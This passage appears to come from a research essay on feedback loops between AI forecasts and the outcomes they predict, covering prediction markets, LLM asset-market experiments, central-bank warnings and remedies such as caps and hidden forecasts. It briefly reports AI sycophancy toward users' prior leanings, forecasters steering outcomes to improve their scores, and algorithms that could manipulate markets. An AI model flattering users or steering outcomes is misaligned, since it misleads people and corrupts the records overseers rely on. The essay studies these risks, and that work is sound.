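Alexander notes that in a thin prediction market, someone who finds a mistaken price may be able to invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. One AI forecaster with a few followers can therefore move the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 40 cents. An AI forecasts a 60% chance, its followers buy, and the price rises to 55 cents. The first buyers can now sell at a profit, even if the event was never 60% likely.

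If people judge the AI by trading profits, some of its apparent skill comes from its own influence. Following it doesn't improve its record if they judge it by whether events happen, unless the bets affect the events. Alexander mentions one way they might. Bettors have threatened journalists to suppress information that would make them lose, though such cases seem to be rare. The contract also has to settle at $0 or $1, which limits how long a wrong price can last.

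A successful AI trader can also use up its advantage. Alexander asked the Kalshi trader whether the money would grow by the same factor over another seven months. The trader said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were competing for the rest. If this account is right, profits fall as more money follows similar forecasts, which would slow the growth of any one advisor's influence.

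Shares have no date on which their price must equal their fundamental value, so forecasts can keep a price wrong for longer. But the market is much larger, and one advisor's followers usually move it less. To judge whether the loop could be unstable there, we would need to know how much trading follows AI forecasts, how similar the resulting orders are, and how far they move prices. We can't infer any of this from an AI fund's profits, which could come from correcting prices, pushing them or luck.

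With route guidance, the main danger may be retraining rather than drivers switching apps. If drivers rarely change apps, the service's influence would stay steady, but retraining could still cause swings. In the earlier travel-time example, predictions retrained on the latest data settled when half of the drivers followed the service, but not when all of them did. Drivers on a real road could react much less strongly than those in the example.

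### Does influence follow recent accuracy?

Organizations that use many AI forecasters have good reason to reward accuracy. On Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. If Metaculus chose the ten partly by their results on the same questions, hindsight would explain some of the difference between the two teams. The forecasts also weren't changing the outcomes, and giving influence to advisors with good records usually works well under that condition.

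Recent results can be a poor guide when advisors are nearly equal. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament with about fifty questions. Partway through the summer Cup, Alexander found it in 40th place. Only two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, along with two bots. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that other companies' bots were first, fourth and fifth by 20 August. Someone who switched to the highest-ranked bot after each tournament would be responding largely to luck. With strong positive feedback, a lucky start could lock in one advisor's lead.

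People may also ignore a good record. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Alexander, whose movement is campaigning for such a treaty, remained hopeful, reasoning that AI forecasters may be unreliable on questions this unusual. People also can't reward accuracy they don't see, as in the experiment with television contestants. Partial trust weakens feedback too. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) estimated that people in a 69-participant forecasting game who saw advice from two AIs still gave their own first guess about a third of the weight.

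Software could shift influence among advisors faster than people do. Trivedi and colleagues point out that AI can make changes in days that might take an organization months. A company could have a program choose its AI advisor each morning based on the previous week's errors, which would come close to the exponential rule with a high β. Whether that destabilized anything would still depend on how much the company's actions affected the outcome.

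### Do AI advisors make the same mistakes?

Averaging many forecasts removes only the errors that the forecasters don't share. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average forecast's squared error is expected to be

r + (1 − r)/n

times that of a single forecaster. With unrelated errors, ten forecasters reduce it to 10%. With r = 0.5, ten reduce it only to 55%, and no number of forecasters can bring it below 50%.

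Under this formula, adding equally good forecasters never makes the average worse, whatever r is. The poor score of Metaculus's 274 bots therefore probably reflects many of the extra bots being less accurate than the top ten, and we can't infer from it how strongly the bots' errors were correlated.

*Machine Spirits* gives a more direct figure, from a simulated asset market with six different language models. The squared error of their average forecast was 41% of their average individual squared error. With unrelated errors of similar size, it would have been about 17%. By the formula above, 41% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. This is clear evidence of shared error, but not of shared flaws in the models' training, because all six received and responded to the same prices, and any surprise in the price counted as an error for all of them. A cleaner test would use questions whose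 outcomes the forecasters can't influence, and compare the correlation between AI systems' errors with the correlation between people's.

Similar forecasts may all be right or all be wrong. When Alexander asked whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, two AI forecasters answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Whether or not these forecasts are accurate, advisors this close together are unlikely to cause instability through switching. In the two-advisor example, the threshold for β would be about 280 times as high for advisors 1.8 points apart as for advisors 30 points apart.

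Shared AI advice could also make people's decisions more alike. Many researchers instead fear that AI flatters users and pushes them further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied this with 1,510 US adults and 30 kinds of decision, including forecasting the stock market, dividing savings between a safe account and a fund, and sharing money with a stranger.

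Each participant faced ten of the decisions and began each one by indicating which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then decided alone. In the rest, they discussed the decision with an AI for two and a half to four minutes before deciding. In half of these conversations, the AI was instructed to make people feel confident about their initial leaning.

Even the ordinary AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap in choices between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations (p < 0.001). At the 10% significance level, the gap narrowed in 10 of the 30 decisions and widened in one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann had asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no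 AI.

Part of this convergence was towards the truth, since the ordinary AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on decisions with a correct answer. The experiment had no market price that participants' choices could move, and participants didn't choose between advisors with different track records. It therefore supports only one part of the loop, where people who would have taken opposite sides act more alike after consulting an AI. In a market, this could leave fewer traders to take the other side when the AI is wrong.

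### What happens when language models share a market?

*Machine Spirits* recreated an asset market from a 2008 experiment with human participants. Six participants, each run by a language model, forecast the price two periods ahead, for 50 periods, and each always had one-sixth of the influence on the price. The fundamental price was 60, and the researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. They tested 15 models, first in markets where all six participants used the same one. The table compares some of them with the human markets.

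| Participants | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods from start to peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles, three stayed at or very near the fundamental price, and the other seven made smaller errors without a bubble. Most of the bubbles grew faster than those produced by humans and took longer to burst. More capable models were not always more stable. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it could reason before answering, but not when the researchers turned its reasoning off, apparently because weaker models extrapolate in less sophisticated ways.

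The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of them had produced bubbles on their own, but a bubble formed in 52% of the 50 runs. In 12% of runs, the bubble came in the second half, after a fairly calm start. The price rose well above 650, which it could not have done unless the two models that normally forecast 60 had changed their approach.

In further runs, the researchers put either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting the fundamental price, but started to follow the trend when its forecasts earned little. This resembles the switching in Brock and Hommes's model, except that each AI changed its forecasting method while its influence stayed the same.

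| Sixth participant | Its average earnings | Average earnings of each Qwen3-14B | Periods from start to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 |

(A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points. With six copies of Qwen3-14B, bubbles took 6.6 periods to peak.)

Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other participants' forecasts, which raised its earnings and made bubbles sharper. In a second market, GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously and made bubbles slower to form, but earned less than the models around it. If influence had depended on accuracy, it would probably have moved towards Gemini-3-Flash in the first market and away from GPT-5 Mini in the second, so the more destabilizing participants would have gained influence in both. But earnings measure accuracy only roughly, because they fall to zero for any error above 7, and changing the participants'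 influence would also have changed the prices they reacted to. Testing this would require running the market with influence that depends on accuracy.

Markets were calmer in other experiments. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, prices moved towards the fundamental value under both positive and negative feedback, though more slowly under positive feedback. The forecasters were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with fixed, equal influence, and their strategies varied less than people's. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models trading in an experimental market mostly kept prices near the fundamental value. A few models produced mild bubbles, and the models' portfolios ended up more similar than those of human traders.

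*Machine Spirits* suggests that earlier experiments may have looked stable because their participants were too similar. That can't be the whole explanation, since some of the bubbles in its own experiments formed among six copies of one model. The choice of model matters, and differences in market design may matter too.

When the researchers questioned the three models that stayed near the fundamental price, all of them knew something about the 2008 experiment or its main result, which may have contributed to their stability. But o3 also recognized the experiment and formed a bubble in every run, so such knowledge doesn't guarantee stability. All of these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and the results varied so much between models that they are a poor guide to newer ones.

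### What have central banks concluded?

Central banks worry mainly that many traders will react in the same way. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour, and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilize markets. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's concern about traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data. It also reports a warning that AI agents could withdraw deposits faster than banks can respond. Such withdrawals would speed up the self-fulfilling bank failure that Merton described, even if the agents were no more likely than people to panic.

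Reuters also notes that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a risk to the financial system. They were worried about cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so this figure provides little evidence about forecasting loops.

The European Central Bank has focused on firms' dependence on the same suppliers. Weistroffer (2026), in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*, finds that institutions that use the same technology can share risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats reliance on a few outside providers as an operational risk. An outage at one provider could disrupt many firms even if their forecasts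 differed. Firms with different providers could still trade alike if their models were trained on similar data, so counting suppliers doesn't reliably measure how correlated forecasts are.

In a policy paper, the Bank of England warned that similar models and data could lead firms to take similar positions, but said that AI could also reduce herding through better risk management and more personalized investment strategies, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. In June 2026, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden said that AI "could amplify volatility" when markets are under stress, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

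These are statements about what could happen. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank has also begun to test the risk with scenario analysis and simulations, and is studying with other countries' authorities how AI agents might affect trading. The tests focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse. According to Allmind's summary of the Bank's letter to Parliament, the Bank did not yet see firms using advanced AI in ways that threaten the whole system. A simulation in which each AI's influence is fixed could show whether similar AI traders deepen a sell-off. Testing whether rewarding accuracy makes the sell-off worse would also require letting the simulated investors change advisors as it unfolds.

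## What can keep influence earned from accuracy stable?

An organization that follows several AI advisors can intervene at different points in the feedback loop. It can limit how much and how quickly an advisor's track record changes its influence, judge advisors on outcomes that their forecasts didn't affect, change how models retrain, or rely on forecasts that affect the outcome less. Each remedy has a drawback, and some work for only one kind of feedback.

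The two advisors who always forecast 1 and 0 allow an exact comparison. If m is advisor 1's lead in influence, the exponential rule gives

m' = tanh(βκm/2)

and equal influence, m = 0, is stable while β|κ| is below 2. Real advisors learn, so the thresholds below illustrate how the remedies work and don't predict where a real market would become unstable.

### Moving influence more slowly

Suppose influence moves only part of the way each period, closing a fraction δ of the gap between the current shares and those the exponential rule would assign. This would happen if, for example, half of a company's departments reconsidered their choice of advisor each month (δ = 0.5). The map becomes

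m' = (1 − δ)m + δ × tanh(βκm/2)

and its slope at m = 0 is 1 − δ + δβκ/2. With negative feedback, the slope stays above −1 as long as

β|κ| < 4/δ − 2

This limit is 2 at δ = 1, 6 at δ = 0.5 and 38 at δ = 0.1, so slower updating can stop even strong alternation. It doesn't change the threshold for positive feedback, where the slope exceeds 1 whenever βκ is above 2. It doesn't change the long-run shares either, because no gap remains to close at a steady state. At β = 4 and κ = 1, the winner still ends with 97.9% of the influence but takes longer to get there.

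Slower updating can even protect a locked-in leader. When all influence can move at once, one large shock can shift it to the rival. At δ = 0.1, the worst possible month reduces the leader's share only from 97.9% to 88.1%, and the leader then recovers.

Slower updating also delays the shift of influence to an advisor that really is better. Without feedback, closing 90% of the gap takes 22 periods at δ = 0.1, compared with 4 at δ = 0.5. Slower updating can't help if the price is unstable for other reasons, as in the goods market with a costly perfect forecast. Longer track records had similarly mixed effects in the asset-market models.

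Developers can apply the same idea to retraining. In the travel-time example with a = −1.2, full retraining made each error 20% larger than the last. If the developer moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest travel time, each error is a tenth the size of the last. Anagnostides and colleagues mention earlier work that stabilized learning by separating the speed of model updates from the speed of the data shifts they cause.

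Releasing models less often doesn't have this effect by itself. Under "lazy deployment", developers make several adjustments on one model's data before releasing the next. If they make four half-steps before each release, the forecast covers 94% of the gap, and each error is again about 6% larger than the last. Another option is to train on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that this can improve on the best worst-case guarantee for retraining on the latest data alone.

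### Guaranteed shares and caps

An organization could instead always split a fraction η of influence equally and let accuracy determine the rest. The map is then

m' = (1 − η) × tanh(βκm/2)

with slope (1 − η)βκ/2 at m = 0. The threshold rises to 2/(1 − η) for both lock-in and alternation, because the guarantee weakens every shift of influence in either direction.

A cap on influence has no effect until an advisor reaches it, so the slope and the threshold near equal influence are the same as before. The system still moves away from equal influence, but the cap limits how far it can go. The table compares the rules at β = 4. In the last column there is no feedback and the outcome is always 1, so advisor 1 is always right.

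| Rule | Lock-in threshold | Alternation threshold | Long-run share, κ = 1 | Long-run share, κ = −1 | Share of an advisor who is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 2 | 2 | 97.9% | 97.9% and 2.1% in turn | 98.2% |
| Half of the gap per period | 2 | 6 | 97.9% | 50% | 98.2%, after a delay |
| 60% always split equally | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 69.3% |
| Cap of 70% | 2 | 2 | 70% | 70% and 30% in turn | 70% |

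(The fourth column shows the winner's share, or 50% if nobody wins.)

When one advisor is always right, the 60% guarantee and the 70% cap both raise the error of the average forecast from 0.02 to about 0.3. The guarantee removes the instability, while the cap only limits its size. But a cap doesn't reduce accuracy unless an advisor reaches it, and it limits the effect of accidents. In the laboratory market where a participant typed 602.8, an advisor with all the influence who typed that instead of 60 would have raised the price by about 517. With a 30% cap, the increase would have been at most 155.

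Both rules depend on the advisors being different models. A developer who sold one model under three names could get three guaranteed shares of influence, or three times the cap.

Learning theorists use guaranteed shares for another purpose, to let an algorithm adapt when the best advisor changes. One such rule, fixed share, is Hedge with a guarantee added. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) bounds its regret, and *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) applies it to investment. Under positive feedback, Hedge alone locks in at every positive β. With a guarantee, equal influence is stable while βκ is below 2η/(1 − η). This limit is only 0.22 at η = 0.1, so a small guarantee protects a system that adds up errors over its whole history only if the feedback is weak.

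Guaranteeing each advisor a share of influence can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much the advisors differ in skill. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, discusses why equal weights are often hard to beat. One explanation is that weights based on past errors are uncertain, and this uncertainty can reduce accuracy more than better weighting improves it. If the advisors are similarly good, guaranteed shares may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, or even improve it.

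Spreading influence across advisors sacrifices more accuracy when one advisor stands out. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models ranked 30 crowdfunding projects by how much money they would raise, while the campaigns were still running. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final one, and every combination of models tested did worse. But the best model was known only after the campaigns ended, and 30 projects were too few to separate it reliably from rivals with correlations of 0.67 to 0.71.

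*AIA Forecaster* (2025) also found that a simple average of AI forecasts was a strong baseline, but an AI supervisor that resolved disagreements between the forecasts did substantially better. A supervisor can use the better forecast on each question without shifting influence after every result. But if everyone follows the supervisor, it becomes the only advisor with influence.

### Judging advisors on outcomes they did not affect

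Self-produced accuracy disappears if people judge advisors on what would have happened without their forecasts. In the two-advisor example, let that outcome be a. Advisor 1's next share is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β(2a − 1)))

whatever its current share is, so neither lock-in nor alternation can occur at any β. With a = 0.6 and β = 4, advisor 1 has the better forecast and gets 69% of the influence from any starting point. Under ordinary scoring with κ = 1, advisor 2 could end with 94%.

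The difficulty is observing a. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed hiding some forecasts at random. Their "oracle" is an AI system that only answers questions. With a small probability, nobody sees its answer, and an automated system scores the answer against the eventual outcome. Answers that people do see earn nothing, so the oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers. (Joint scoring rules also remove a reason to steer, but do so through competition.)

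Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, the network learns to forecast 6, but publishing that number raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would have to be 10.5 to match the profit that followed.

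In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a forecast made as if nobody will read it no longer describes the actual situation once somebody does. Heitzig proposes publishing a range instead, set by a fixed mathematical rule so that the forecaster can't choose among several self-consistent answers. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to a self-fulfilling one. The objection matters less if hidden forecasts are used only to choose which advisor to follow. An organization could then correct that advisor's forecasts for people's reactions, if it can estimate those reactions.

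Withholding forecasts works best when there are many separate cases, such as patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give women with high scores aspirin, which lowers their risk. If developers retrain the score on these women, it will underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a random group, giving this group standard care, and retraining on its outcomes. Women who received a score but no aspirin can't replace this group, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

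The women without scores are worse off because doctors can't target aspirin to them as accurately. But a larger group without scores makes the score more accurate for everyone else, so the developers have to balance that benefit against the harm to the group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of size N. With 1,000 times as many patients, the total harm would be about 100 times as high, or a tenth as much per patient.

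*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) warns that withholding scores without consent may damage trust in the health system. Relying on volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems but can bias the new score and so harm other patients. Randomizing whole groups, such as clinics, may be easier to justify than randomizing individuals.

An organization doesn't have to withhold its forecasts if it can estimate their effect on the outcome and subtract it. This is usually hard because the features a model uses completely determine its forecast, so the data can't show which of the two caused the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that an analyst can separate their effects when the forecasts are partly random, when the deployed model is overparameterized (more flexible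 than the task requires), or when the forecasts take only a few distinct values. All three cases require a record of the forecasts.

The estimate of the feedback doesn't have to be exact. If people believe the feedback is k when it is κ, and correct the outcomes accordingly, feedback of κ − k remains in the track records. Equal influence is stable if β|κ − k| is below 2. At β = 4 and κ = 1, any estimate between 0.5 and 1.5 is good enough. At β = 40, the estimate would have to be between 0.95 and 1.05.

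Withholding forecasts fails when everyone faces the same outcome. An asset has only one price, for example, so if one advisor's forecast is hidden, the other advisors' forecasts can still move it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that people who hide one oracle's answer must not then ask a second oracle the same question.

For example, suppose advisors A and B forecast 1, advisor C forecasts 0, and the outcome is the average of the forecasts that people see. If A's forecast is hidden, the outcome is 0.5 and A misses by 0.5. If C's is hidden, the outcome is 1 and C misses by 1. A looks more accurate only because B agrees with it, so hiding one forecast at a time would favour AI advisors that resemble each other.

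Hiding every forecast at once would avoid this, but it would leave everyone without advice, and track records would grow slowly. If a market went without forecasts in one month out of 20, collecting three scored outcomes would take about five years. A navigation service could instead withhold forecasts in only some cities. For a single price, it is more practical to estimate the feedback, for example with the small random orders that Schmitt analysed.

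### Retraining with fewer deployments

In 2026, Farina and Perdomo developed a method that stabilizes the retraining of one model. Like low-regret algorithms, it produces a stable mixture of models, meaning that no single model's average loss on the same data could have been lower than the mixture's by more than a tolerance ε.

The number of deployments that low-regret algorithms need grows as a power of 1/ε. If the loss is convex, the new method needs only about d × log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of model parameters. Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. Their example is a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

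The method tracks a region of candidate models. It deploys one from the middle, collects data on how people respond, and calculates which direction lowers the loss on that data. It then discards the part of the region on the other side and repeats. Once the region is small enough, it calculates how to weight the models it has already deployed, without deploying any more.

With one parameter, the method repeatedly halves the range of possible predictions. In the earlier school example, pupils with a predicted dropout risk of at least 50% get help and graduate, and all others drop out. The method first deploys a prediction of 50%. Nobody drops out, so it discards everything above 50%. It then deploys 25%, everyone drops out, and it discards everything below 25%. The next two predictions are 37.5% and 43.75%. An equal mixture of 43.75% and 50% has an average squared error of 0.283, compared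 with 0.25 for the best constant prediction on the same data. Each further deployment roughly halves this difference, which is below 0.0005 after ten deployments in total.

Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% could be stable because it leads to milder treatment than the patient's untreated risk warrants, and that treatment leaves the risk at 30%.

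The guarantee also has limits for AI advisors. Without a convex loss, a stable mixture may not exist, and a large neural network has so many parameters that d × log(1/ε) deployments would be impractical. The method also assumes that the data depend only on the currently deployed model. This fails if an advisor's influence depends on its past accuracy, or if rivals affect the same outcome. Farina and Perdomo leave such cases to future work.

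### Forecasting further ahead

Forecasting over a longer period can weaken the feedback from forecasts to outcomes. Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?* with 240 participants, in groups of ten, across 63 asset markets. Some participants forecast the price one period ahead, and others the average price over the next ten periods. A computer traded on their forecasts. In the underlying model, the price responds less to forecasts when investors plan further ahead.

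In the table, feedback is how much the price rises if everyone's forecast rises by 1. The third column assumes everyone expects the last price to continue. The last column counts markets in which the price moved significantly closer to its fundamental value, according to a statistical estimate of where it was heading.

| Long-horizon forecasters | Feedback | Periods for a price gap to halve | Markets moving towards the fundamental price |
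|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 13.5 | Fewer than half |
| 30% | 0.86 | 4.6 | Fewer than two-thirds |
| 50% | 0.82 | 3.5 | Most |
| All | 0.75 | 2.4 | All but one |

In the markets Evans and colleagues studied, having 30% long-horizon forecasters reduced the average distance from the fundamental price by 45% of that price. Volatility also fell significantly, but more than a third of the markets still failed to converge. With 50% long-horizon forecasters, the distance fell by a further 12%, and replacing the remaining short-horizon forecasters made no significant difference. These results support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters is enough to bring convergence.

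Along with weaker feedback, differences in how participants forecast over the two horizons contributed to stability. These differences appeared even within the same market. Among short-horizon forecasters, 56% behaved in a way consistent with chasing trends. More than a third of long-horizon forecasters instead seemed to update more slowly, moving their last forecast only part of the way towards the latest price. Long-horizon forecasters also disagreed more with one another, which made it harder for the group to settle on a shared trend. AI advisors that gave similar long-range forecasts might not provide the stabilising effect of this disagreement.

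Long-range forecasts are harder to make and take longer to check. In this experiment, a full forecast error took ten periods to observe, so a track record would build up slowly. The design also fixed every participant's influence, so the results don't show whether long-horizon forecasters would keep theirs if it depended on accuracy, especially during a bubble, when trend followers can have the better recent record. An organization that wanted the stabilizing effect of long-horizon forecasters could reserve a share of influence for them.
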